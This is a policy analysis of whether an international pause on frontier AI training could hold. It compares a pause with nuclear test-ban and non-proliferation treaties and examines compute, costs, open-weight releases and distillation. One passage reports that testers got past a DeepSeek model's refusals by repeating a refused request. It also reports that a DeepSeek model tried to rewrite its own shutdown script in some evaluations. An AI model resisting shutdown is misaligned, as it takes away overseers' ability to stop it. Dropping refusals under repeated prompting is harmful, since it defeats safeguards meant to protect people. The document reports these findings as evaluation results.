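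The nuclear powers also had a substitute for testing, as the armed forces had in 1963. The treaty permits computer simulation and "subcritical" experiments, which use nuclear material but do not start a self-sustaining chain reaction. IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026), by a member of the physicians' movement against nuclear weapons, reports that critics complained about these exemptions in 1996. After visiting the Nevada site, Kwong reported in *Major Powers Stopped Nuclear Tests in 1998* (2024) that Marvin Adams, who was in charge of maintaining the American stockpile, could not imagine a technical problem that a test would be the best way to solve.

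The substitute works much better for maintaining old warheads than for designing new ones. The US National Academy of Sciences concluded in 2012 that even experienced nuclear powers were unlikely to be able to deploy really new types of strategic weapon without several multi-kiloton tests. So the 1996 ban partly fits the argument of Emery-Xu and colleagues that great powers give up a military technology only when they have a substitute. The ban limits their ability to develop new weapons, but they already had arsenals they trusted.

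The moratorium is now in more danger than at any time since 1998. On 30 October 2025 President Trump announced that he had ordered nuclear testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. His energy secretary said a few days later that Trump meant tests without a nuclear explosion, while Trump said that Russia and China were testing secretly. Lederer (2026) reported in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* that both countries deny it. In 2026 the US government accused China of setting off a very small nuclear explosion near its Lop Nur test site in June 2020.

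Nobody has independently confirmed this. In October, Daryl Kimball said in the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) that data from the treaty's network and other civilian seismic stations were inconclusive. On 30 September, the US nuclear weapons agency, the NNSA, set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada to improve its ability to detect low-yield nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026). According to Trevithick's *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (2026), the blast imitated a "decoupled" test, in which a large underground cavity muffles the shock.

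The treaty provides for short-notice on-site inspections only once it is in force, and the missing ratifications prevent that. Without inspections, the dispute over Lop Nur rests on ambiguous seismic records, much as the disputes of the early 1960s did. But Stimson Center's *Never a More Important Time to Halt a Nuclear Arms Race* points out that no one has declared or detected a nuclear explosion since 2017.

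Kwong worried that one test could set off others. In her example, a Russian test would probably lead the United States to test, followed by China, India and Pakistan. If so, any one of those governments could end the moratorium without having a legal veto. But North Korea's six tests did not lead any other country to resume testing. An informal halt can evidently survive some holdouts, but perhaps not one that the other nuclear powers see as a serious rival.

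### The Non-Proliferation Treaty's bargain

The Non-Proliferation Treaty divides its members into two classes. The five that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) may keep their weapons, but promise not to pass them on and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology.

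The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty needed ratification by the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and any 40 other states. No other specific country had to ratify it, so it could take effect in 1970 without France or China, and without several countries that had weapons programmes or soon would, including India, Israel, Pakistan, South Africa, Argentina and Brazil. Membership rose from 46 countries to 91 by 1975, and France and China both joined in 1992.

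Carl Robichaud, who funds work on nuclear risk, wrote in Asterisk that the early treaty was "more signal than barrier". Governments strengthened it later, especially after India's 1974 nuclear test, when supplier countries began to agree on which nuclear exports required inspections. They could add those controls because the treaty already existed.

Four countries have nuclear weapons today besides the five that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states. Israel, India and Pakistan never joined the treaty. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested its first nuclear device in 2006. South Africa built six bombs while outside the treaty, then dismantled them and joined.

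### Mallaby's proposal and the dispute over the record

In *Foreign Affairs* in 2026, Sebastian Mallaby, the biographer of Google DeepMind chief Demis Hassabis, argued for an AI counterpart to this treaty. He wanted governments to negotiate joint safety principles. He feared, among other things, that "follower labs" would build automated hacking systems on open-weight models, and that nobody could then prevent others from using them.

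His choice of the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a model fits that fear, because the treaty mainly restrains followers. It did little to restrain the leaders, and the United States and the Soviet Union still had some 57,000 nuclear weapons between them when the Cold War ended. A pause on frontier training would instead bind the leaders first, as a test ban does, so the Non-Proliferation Treaty's record is only indirect evidence about whether a pause could work.

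The Washington Free Beacon replied in August 2026 that the record shows why an AI treaty would fail. There were five nuclear-armed states when the treaty was ratified, it argued, and four more have acquired the bomb since. It credited American power with most of the restraint that did occur, because allies such as Japan and South Korea believed the United States would defend them. It noted that most South Koreans now want their own weapons. (It also thought that open-weight models had already spread too far for Mallaby's plan.)

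The count of four is a little too high, since Robichaud dates Israel's first bomb to 1967, before the treaty existed. The count also mixes members with non-members. North Korea is the only country that joined the treaty as a non-nuclear state and went on to build a bomb. That record makes the treaty look more effective than it was, because countries that badly wanted the bomb could stay out. Iraq, Libya and Syria also had illicit programmes while they were members, though none of them produced a weapon.

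Defenders of the treaty compare today's nine nuclear states with the number officials once expected. Kennedy's fear of 15 or more nuclear powers drew on a secret study by his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, who named eight countries that might acquire the bomb within ten years: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. Four of them eventually did, though South Africa later gave up its weapons. After India's test in 1974, the CIA listed ten more countries with the potential and incentives to follow. Only Pakistan, North Korea and South Africa have acquired nuclear weapons since.

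This comparison is weaker than it looks, because the forecasters generally assumed that any country able to build a bomb would want one, and they may have been wrong. Robichaud himself believes that most governments weighed the advantages and disadvantages and decided against building one. The low number of nuclear states could therefore mean that the treaty worked or that few countries were ever going to arm.

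Robichaud and the Free Beacon disagree less about American protection than their conclusions suggest. Robichaud lists security guarantees first among the causes of restraint, along with export controls and the threat of sanctions or force, and thinks the norm against acquiring the bomb may have mattered even more. Guarantees can't be the whole explanation, because Sweden, which was on McNamara's list, gave up its weapons programme without belonging to any alliance. The guarantees also support the case for building an AI agreement on two powers, since Washington and Moscow each restrained their own allies.

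The Free Beacon makes a stronger argument when it doubts that Washington could offer comparable guarantees for AI. It is hard to see what promise would make a government that already faces constant attacks comfortable without advanced cyber tools. A treaty could offer access to the leaders' models, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty offered civilian nuclear technology, but that benefit would not protect a government from attack.

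Each failure would also do more harm with AI. Pakistan built a bomb without arming everyone else, although the Pakistani scientist A.Q. Khan sold nuclear technology abroad. But a single published hacking model is available to anyone who can run it, so a treaty on such models could fail completely if it had as many exceptions as the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

### Large memberships and the power to block

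Under the 1968 treaty's rule, the three governments named in it could prevent it from taking effect, and nobody else could. The 1996 treaty gave that power to 44. It is tempting to conclude that 44 was simply too many, but much shorter lists would have left it stuck as well:

| Ratifications required for the 1996 treaty | Missing in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| The 44 listed states | 9 |
| The eight states assumed able to test in 1996 | 6 (all but Britain and France) |
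| The five recognised nuclear powers | 3 (United States, Russia, China) |
| The three original parties of 1963 | 2 (United States, Russia) |
| Any 65 states | 0 |

If the 1996 treaty had needed ratification only by Washington, Moscow and London, as the 1963 treaty did, the US Senate's vote against it in 1999 would still have stopped it. If it had instead needed a set number of ratifications from any countries, it would have entered into force long ago, even with 179 members. The number of members therefore matters much less than whether each one can block the whole agreement.

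The critics' argument about AI depends on the same point. A larger group is less likely to agree unanimously, but that is a problem only if everyone has to agree before a treaty takes effect. If a pause treaty had to wait for every country with a large data centre, each would have the blocking power that India had in 1996, even countries that could never train a frontier model. Negotiators could avoid this by letting the treaty take effect once the necessary parties ratify it and allowing others to join later.

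Even the Non-Proliferation Treaty gives every member a veto over some decisions. According to Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, the treaty's review conference in May 2026 ended without an agreed document, although the chair had cut the draft down to the treaty's most basic principles. The treaty stayed in force because it did not depend on that document.

But a better rule for entry into force can't make up for the absence of a necessary party. If 65 ratifications had been enough, the 1996 treaty would be in force today without the United States, Russia or China, and its inspectors would still have no right to visit China's test site at Lop Nur.

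## How many actors can train a frontier model

In early 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, counted three to five American companies and one Chinese company at the frontier. His American figure still holds, but China now has several developers not far behind.

### The developers

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's computing power, follows five leading American developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and xAI (now part of SpaceX). In China, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI train models that trail the best American ones by some months.

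The count depends on how far behind the best model a developer can be and still qualify. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) placed 179 models on a single capability scale by combining their scores on 38 benchmarks, or standard tests. The best model's score rose by about 0.55 units a year. The ten most capable models, which came from several companies, were within about 0.2 units of one another, or roughly four months of progress at that rate.

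The ranking of companies also changes quickly. Claude Opus 4, the highest-placed Anthropic model in the paper's table of examples, scored 0.39 units below OpenAI's GPT-5, a gap of more than eight months at the trend rate. A year later, some of Anthropic's models were advancing the frontier. When counting actors for a pause, it makes sense to include companies that trail the leaders, because a company a year behind could overtake leaders who had stopped for longer than that.

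### Who has the chips

Epoch AI measures compute in "H100-equivalents", each equal to the capacity of one H100, a chip Nvidia released in 2022. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, a quarter of the world's total. Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the total by Epoch AI's count, up from 63 per cent in early 2024.

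According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips that China makes itself. The American share of new compute reached 78 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to the Taiwanese reporter 何's (2026) article on the same data, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. China has about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips by number, but relies more on weaker ones.

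Epoch AI's ownership data give Chinese companies a smaller share, just over 5 per cent. The data exclude smuggled chips and computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025 (range 290,000 to 1.6 million). Adding the central estimate raises the Chinese share to about 8 per cent, which accounts for most of the discrepancy.

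The largest data centres are even more concentrated. China had three of the 60 or so giant AI data centres running or under construction in July 2026 (Liang, 2026, *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*). One Chinese site, Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, by one estimate (Cottier, 2026, *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*). But developers can spread a training run over several sites, so a list of the biggest data centres does not include everyone who could train a large model.

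Owning chips and training frontier models are also largely separate businesses. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their hardware from cloud companies. OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and the five leading American developers together probably used less than half, according to Epoch AI. Cloud companies could rent some of the remaining compute to a newcomer, unless their governments forbade it.

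Everyone else's compute has also grown, even as the share held by the five big owners has risen. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that world capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate it grew about eightfold between early 2024 and the end of 2025, while the share outside the five companies fell from 37 to 29 per cent, so everyone else's compute grew about sixfold. If a pause forbids training above a fixed amount of compute, an outsider's ability to exceed the limit depends on how much compute it has, not on its share of the world total.

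### The cost of a frontier run

Developers usually keep the compute and cost of their training runs secret, so the figures here are rough estimates. If a run takes 10^26 FLOP and each H100 performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second, about 40 per cent of its rated speed, the run needs about 70 million chip-hours, or 32,000 H100s working for three months. Renting the chips at an assumed $2 per chip-hour would cost about $140 million, while buying them at the H100's launch price of $34,000 each would cost about $1.1 billion.

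A $140 million training run is small compared with what a leading developer spends. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. The run would be less than 2 per cent of that quarter's bill. Developers also pay for experiments, failed runs and the computing power that answers customers' requests. A newcomer who already knew how to train the model could skip many of the experiments, so copying a frontier model may be much cheaper than building it first.

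### The companies that make the chips

A newcomer without enough chips has few places to get them. Epoch AI's account of the supply chain names very few companies at each step:

| Step | Companies | Home |
|---|---|---|
| Designing AI chips | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD | United States |
| | Huawei | China |
| Making advanced chips | TSMC | Taiwan |
| Making high-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung | South Korea |
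| | Micron | United States |
| Making extreme ultraviolet lithography machines | ASML | Netherlands |

High-bandwidth memory is the fast memory attached to an AI chip. Lithography machines print the chip's circuits, and only ASML makes the machines that print the finest ones. TSMC manufactures nearly all the world's AI chips, whoever designs them.

According to Epoch AI, the four American designers used more than 90 per cent of the world's high-bandwidth memory and of the advanced packaging that joins it to the chip in 2025. All three memory makers had effectively sold out, and Epoch AI expected the shortage to last through 2027. China had been a major buyer of this memory until American export controls cut off most of the trade after December 2024. A government that wanted to limit a holdout's future supply would need to deal with only a handful of companies.

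But controlling future supply would not be enough. Huawei has its own manufacturing chain, which produced about 6 per cent of the world's AI chips in 2025. Chips are also smuggled into China, and even Epoch AI's lowest estimate of the amount, 290,000 H100-equivalents, is nine times the 32,000 chips needed for the run in the example above.

Chips already sold would also remain useful. Designers had shipped about 20 million AI chips by late 2025. For recent leading chips, the median time between a chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years. An export ban would therefore slow a holdout's growth immediately but leave it with usable chips for several years.

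### Why governments may be the number that matters

The American government has jurisdiction over the five leading American developers and over the five companies that own most of the world's AI compute. Google and Meta are in both groups. OpenAI and Anthropic rent their chips, so the government could restrain them directly or through their cloud providers. China's government has similar power over its own developers. If each government accepted responsibility for its companies, at least eight developers would count as two parties.

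Those two governments would cover about 82 per cent of the AI compute sold since 2022. Liang reported that the giant data centres had capacity equal to 12 million H100s, or 27 per cent of all deployed AI compute, which implies a world total of about 44 million. The 18 per cent not covered would be roughly 8 million H100s, enough for 250 runs of 10^26 FLOP at the same time.

Most of those chips are doing other work, and few of their owners employ people who could train a frontier model, so they don't add 250 parties whose agreement a pause would need. But a company trying to evade the pause could try to rent the chips, so the countries where they are located would also have to enforce it, or at least let others check compliance.

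Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands also matter because their companies could supply a holdout. All three rely on American security support, which makes them somewhat like Britain in 1963. But Britain wanted the test ban, whereas these countries would lose valuable exports by refusing to supply a holdout. The parties to the 1963 treaty had no comparable way to keep France and China from testing. In this respect, an AI pause looks easier, at least while a frontier model needs many advanced chips.

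### Anthropic's disclosure of December 2026

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26 FLOP. Outsiders had generally assumed that Claude models took more compute. The same day, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's internal data on training progress in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026).

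Another co-founder, Sam McCandlish, said this mattered for regulation because much of the recent improvement had come from better algorithms rather than more compute, the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He added that as AI does more of the research on algorithms, capabilities could advance even faster without much larger training runs.

Anthropic called 10^26 FLOP a starting point for regulation when it supported SB 53, a California law on frontier developers. McCandlish has since warned that a threshold at that level could miss capable models. Since June the company has recommended 10^25 instead. It expects the lower threshold to cover more of its own models than of most rivals', because it believes it trains more efficiently.

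If Anthropic is right about this, its rivals can't yet match Claude with the same compute, and newcomers certainly can't, which limits the number of actors for now. But the obstacle is then knowledge, which can spread without chip shipments, so the number could grow.

In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called the disclosure really bad news for agreements that depend on verifying compute. The post cited "Plan A", a proposal to publish advances in algorithms on the assumption that inspectors were watching every computing cluster large enough to exploit them. If much smaller clusters are enough, publishing those advances helps secret projects. Another user concluded that such a pause could not last as long as its designers had hoped.

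Vladimir Nesov, replying to the post, pointed out that "most" allows exceptions. He suspected that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, had used more than 10^26 FLOP. He lowered his guess for the Opus 4 line from about 50,000 H100s' worth of compute to about 25,000, close to the estimate of 32,000 above. If the most dangerous capabilities appear only in the larger models, compute would remain a barrier for longer.

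Kaplan's article was mainly about a different kind of limit, proposed by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. He suggested that labs agree on common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Labs would not cross a limit until they got better at understanding and monitoring their models.

Better algorithms would not weaken a limit on loss as they weaken a compute threshold, because loss reflects what a model has learned rather than how much compute its training used. But a limit on loss doesn't cover the later stage of training that teaches a model to solve scientific problems and write code. It is also of little use against a holdout, because inspectors can estimate compute from chips and electricity use but can measure an unreleased model's loss only if the developer lets them.

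### A sixfold fall in compute each year

Ho and colleagues estimated how quickly better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability. They assumed that a model's capability depends on its training compute and on the quality of its algorithms:

C = k log F + b

Here C is capability, F is training compute, k is the gain from extra compute and b is the quality of the algorithms. The estimate of k comes from comparing large and small models within each of three generations of Meta's LLaMA. Models of the same generation share a training method, so differences between them mostly reflect compute. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among frontier models. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

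Applied to a model that needs 10^26 FLOP today, with the same assumptions about chips and rent as before, this gives:

| | Compute needed | H100s for three months | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 10^26 FLOP | 32,000 | $140 million |
| In one year | 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP | 5,400 | $23 million |
| In two years | 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP | 900 | $4 million |

The number of actors this adds depends on how unevenly compute is distributed among companies and governments. These estimates assume that ten developers could train such a model today, the five American ones and five others, mostly Chinese. If the number of actors with a given amount of compute is inversely proportional to that amount, a sixfold annual fall in the requirement would raise the total to 60 after one year and 360 after two. If the number is inversely proportional only to the square root of that amount, the total would be about 25 after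 one year and 60 after two.

Both estimates assume that new methods reach everyone immediately and that any actor with enough chips also has the staff and data, which biases the numbers upward. The estimates are also biased downward because they assume that nobody acquires more chips. The smaller pair seems more realistic, since many organisations that could afford $4 million are likely to lack the necessary skilled people and trade secrets. Even so, 60 is far more than the five or so companies that defenders of a pause usually have in mind.

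The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed falls fourfold each year if they use only the LLaMA 2 models, and twentyfold if they use only LLaMA 3.1. Their full range runs from no improvement to a fiftyfold fall. A fiftyfold fall would reduce the compute needed to 2 × 10^24 FLOP in a single year.

Small actors might benefit less than the average suggests. Ho and colleagues assumed that better algorithms help equally at every scale, but many advances work well only in large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gave an example with invented numbers, in which the same technique makes a 10^20 FLOP run 1.1 times as efficient and a 10^25 FLOP run four times as efficient. If algorithms follow this pattern, the compute needed might fall fairly quickly from 10^26 FLOP at first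 and then more slowly.

However, a follower who uses distillation may need less compute than Ho and colleagues' calculation implies. They excluded distilled models because distillation disturbs the relation between compute and capability.

The newcomers in this example would only match today's frontier. Without a pause, the leaders would have moved further ahead by then, using the same methods with more chips. During a pause the leaders do not advance, so more actors reach the limit each year.

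A fixed compute threshold also weakens over time. If governments banned runs above 10^25 FLOP, a capability that needs 10^26 today would be achievable within the limit after about 15 months. The same capability would take about two years and seven months to come within the 10^24 limit in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty. Governments could keep lowering the threshold, but each reduction would bring more organisations under the rules, many of them with no interest in frontier AI.

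### Compute for research and for running models

Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which also require compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argued that this favours rules restricting the compute that companies spend on research. A pause that included such rules would slow the fall in training costs as well as stop large runs.

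Tadepalli used a model by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, in which the speed of progress is proportional to research labour raised to the power 0.55 times research compute raised to the power 0.45. If a pause cut research compute by 90 per cent and left labour unchanged, progress would continue at about 35 per cent of its earlier speed. The sixfold annual gain would shrink to about 1.9-fold, and the compute needed for a given capability would take 3.6 years to fall from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP, instead of about 15 months.

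This reply assumes that the amount of research labour stays the same. In the same model, a tenfold increase in labour would more than cancel the 90 per cent cut in compute, and AI systems already do some of that labour. Running them also takes compute, so a strict limit on compute would restrain AI labour as well as experiments. But the limit would have to cover research explicitly. If a pause only capped the size of a single training run, developers could run experiments on the chips reserved for large runs, and efficiency might improve faster than before.

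Running a model at scale also takes far more hardware than many newcomers have. An organisation with 900 H100s might be able to train the model in the two-year example, but it couldn't serve millions of customers or run huge teams of AI agents. This shortage of hardware protects the leaders' commercial and military advantage. It is much less useful for a pause meant to keep a dangerous model from existing, because the organisation could publish the weights and others could run the model on their own chips.

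## Open-weight releases from DeepSeek R1 to Kimi K3

Counting the companies that can train a frontier model leaves out everyone who can download one. The argument from diffusion requires only one capable developer that publishes its weights, because anyone with enough hardware can then run the model and no agreement among the leading developers can undo the release. The best evidence for this argument is two Chinese releases, DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in July 2026.

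### DeepSeek R1, January 2025

R1 is a reasoning model, which means it works through a problem in writing before it answers. DeepSeek published the weights on 20 January 2025, along with a paper on its training method and six smaller models distilled from R1. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, R1 rivalled OpenAI's o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. o1 was a closed model, and its full version was then about six weeks old. R1 was therefore close to the best model the public could use, but not to the best that existed, because OpenAI had already announced a stronger model, o3, which it did not release until April.

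A week later, on 27 January, Nvidia lost about $589 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss in American stock market history. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) attributes the fall to R1, which had reportedly cost less than $6 million to train. Within weeks, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia were offering R1 to their customers.

The $6 million is the price of renting chips for the final training run of V3, the general-purpose model from which DeepSeek made R1. DeepSeek calculated it in its V3 report from about 2.8 million chip-hours at $2 each, and wrote that it left out earlier research and experiments. It therefore covers much less than many people assumed. The figure is believable for that one run, since Epoch AI estimates that V3 took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which would cost about $4.6 million at the chip speed and rent assumed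 above for a frontier run.

DeepSeek has not published the cost of its whole programme, which would also include failed runs, salaries, data and the chips themselves. In November 2025, a figure of $4.6 million also circulated for Moonshot's model Kimi K2 Thinking. Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, said that the number was not official and that the true cost was hard to state because research and experiments made up a major part of it (Lv, 2025, *Moonshot AI’s CEO Says Reported USD4.6 Million Cost of Training Kimi K2*).

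The American government reacted more slowly. Its AI testing centre, CAISI, evaluated DeepSeek's models later in 2025 and found that they lagged behind American models in performance, cost and security, but were contributing to a rapid rise in the worldwide use of Chinese models. According to *Two Loops* (2026), a report by the USCC, the commission that advises Congress on China, American chip export controls had constrained Chinese developers, who organised around open development and rapid deployment instead.

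### Kimi K3, July 2026

Moonshot first offered Kimi K3 as a paid service on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. It released the full weights under its own licence, together with a 47-page technical report. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active at any one time, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the page that accompanies the download. It can read text, images and video.

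Kimi K3 came very close to the best closed models on general tests. It beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at building web pages in a ranking by the evaluator Arena, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). In Arena's broader text ranking, it placed above Opus 4.8, which had been Anthropic's flagship until June, and cost 40 per cent less. Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* ranked it fourth on a widely used index of overall ability, a little behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had caught up. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* put the remaining gap at a couple of weeks.

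Kimi K3 did much worse at hacking. CAISI (2026) and its counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), tested the model before Moonshot published the weights. In one test, models had to break into a simulated company network by completing 32 steps in order. The best American models averaged 28.5 steps and Kimi K3 averaged 17, though it completed all 32 in one of ten attempts. In another, models tried to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. The best American models gained full control in about 20 cases and Kimi K3 in none, but Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying.

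The claim that the gap had shrunk to weeks is therefore defensible for everyday coding, but at least in July it was wrong for the abilities that most worry governments.

The cost of training Kimi K3 is much harder to estimate. A common approximation for training compute is six times the number of active parameters times the number of tokens (pieces of words) in the training data. Moonshot trained the earlier Kimi K2 on about 15.5 trillion tokens. If it used the same amount for Kimi K3, the training run took about 10^25 FLOP, and renting the chips for it would cost roughly $13 million. More data would raise both figures in proportion, and neither includes research.

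The US government reacted faster than it had to R1. Officials considered barring American companies from using Chinese open-weight models, according to reports that PPC Land summarised, and the government threatened Chinese AI companies with investigations and sanctions. None of this prevented the release. Moonshot published the weights 11 days after it began offering the service, so the two testing institutes had time to measure the model, but neither had any power over it.

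### What a download contains

At four bits per parameter, Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.4 terabytes, so holding them in memory requires at least 18 H100s, compared with the 32,000 needed for a three-month training run of 10^26 FLOP. Anyone who downloads the weights and has a small cluster can run, copy and post-train the model, or use its answers to train another one, without Moonshot's knowledge.

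A company that hosts its own model can filter requests, watch for misuse, ban users, repair faults and withdraw the model. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that a developer permanently loses these options when it publishes the weights. The published model keeps its training to refuse harmful requests, but fine-tuning can often undo it. UK AISI got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's refusals without fine-tuning, by repeating a refused request a few times. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that, in an evaluation by Concordia AI, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite the script meant to shut it down in 12 per cent of tests with the provider's filters on and 40 per cent with them off.

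Someone who downloads a model's weights does not get the training data, the tens of thousands of chips or the people who know how to run them. A technical report describes the method but omits much of what the staff learned from failures. R1's history suggests that these things matter. Thousands of organisations could download R1 in January 2025, and its release created a great many users of a near-frontier model but very few new developers of one. A year and a half later, the leading open-weight models still came from a few Chinese developers: Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai, which makes the GLM models.

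### How far open-weight models trail

Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged the best models overall by an average of four months between January and May 2026. It used its Epoch Capabilities Index, which, like Ho and colleagues' scale, combines many benchmarks. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and counted the days since the most recent date on which the best model overall was not significantly better. The average difference in score was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

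That method favours open-weight models, because they count as having caught up with an older model if they beat it in as few as 5 per cent of statistical resamples. If the open-weight model has to score strictly higher, the lag grows to six months. Epoch AI also warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and that leading companies do not always release their best models. Both would make the true gap larger than the estimate.

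UK AISI compared the hacking ability of open-weight and closed models on 70 short tasks and on simulated networks. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks and from nearly seven months earlier on the networks. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. CAISI judged GLM-5.2's overall ability to be similar to that of GPT-5.2, which came out in December 2025. In April, CAISI had put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the US frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

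| Tester | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January–May 2026 | General | Best on each day | 4 months (6 on the stricter rule) |
| CAISI, April 2026 | General | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |
| CAISI, June 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| UK AISI, mid-2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Visual reasoning about furniture assembly | Several | 7 months |
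| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

These figures agree reasonably well, given how differently the testers worked, but they don't show a clear trend. UK AISI found that the gap in hacking was narrowing, while Epoch AI's measure, which used different tests, showed no further narrowing by October. If the leading developers stopped today and the open-weight developers carried on at their recent pace, the public could expect to have models as capable as today's best released ones, without safeguards, in four to eight months. The Future of Life Institute proposed a pause of at least six months in 2023.

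### Distillation and the accusations of 2026

How long the followers could keep up during a pause depends partly on where their progress comes from. A developer can distil a rival's model by sending it many prompts and training on the answers, which needs far less compute than training from scratch. Dario Amodei, writing for Anthropic in July, argued that distillation can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the American frontier but not level with it.

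In June 2026 Anthropic wrote to the US Senate that Alibaba had carried out "the largest known distillation attack" against it, Quartz reported. American officials then accused Moonshot of distilling leading American models to build Kimi K3. China's Ministry of Commerce denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation was widespread in both countries, according to CSET's translation, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. The ministry's two claims are in tension but compatible, because developers routinely distil their own models. Outsiders can't easily check the accusations, because the companies making them hold the records of who sent which prompts.

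The law firm Mishcon de Reya found the complaint hard to accept from an industry that had itself been sued for training on allegedly pirated books. That is a fair point about consistency, but it doesn't bear on whether distillation occurred.

The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain why Kimi K3 was so much weaker at hacking than at other tasks. A plausible reason is that American companies block most hacking requests, so a distiller collects few good examples to train on. If so, closed developers have some influence over what followers can do.

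Heavy reliance on distillation would strengthen the case for a pause, even though opponents often cite distillation as proof that capability leaks. A developer that learns mainly from stronger models has nothing to learn from once it catches up with them. If the leaders paused, such a developer would close the gap over some months and then slow down sharply. If the Chinese ministry is right that Chinese companies don't depend on American models, those companies could keep advancing alone, and a pause would need China's agreement from the start.

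### The dispute of July 2026

The open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), published by 77 organisations on 24 July, urged American policymakers not to restrict open-weight models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Palantir were among the first to sign. Google and OpenAI joined over the weekend, and by August the letter had more than 200 signatories. These included four of the five leading American developers, counting SpaceX as the owner of xAI. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) described Anthropic, the fifth, as the most prominent holdout.

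The signatories argued that open weights let small companies and universities use advanced AI cheaply, keep prices down through competition and free customers from dependence on one supplier. On safety, they said that defenders against cyberattacks need models as good as the attackers', and that many outside researchers would find faults a single company would miss. They also wrote that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure". They admitted that a developer loses control of published weights and that "modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse", but thought a ban was the wrong response.

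David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, had suggested that Anthropic was using safety as a cover for protecting its business. Amodei answered on 27 July that Anthropic had never advocated a ban. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and he pointed out that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about criminals, who would use them anyway. He asked for three other measures:

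- stricter controls on sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, including action against smuggling
- a crackdown on distillation at industrial scale
- mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, before release.

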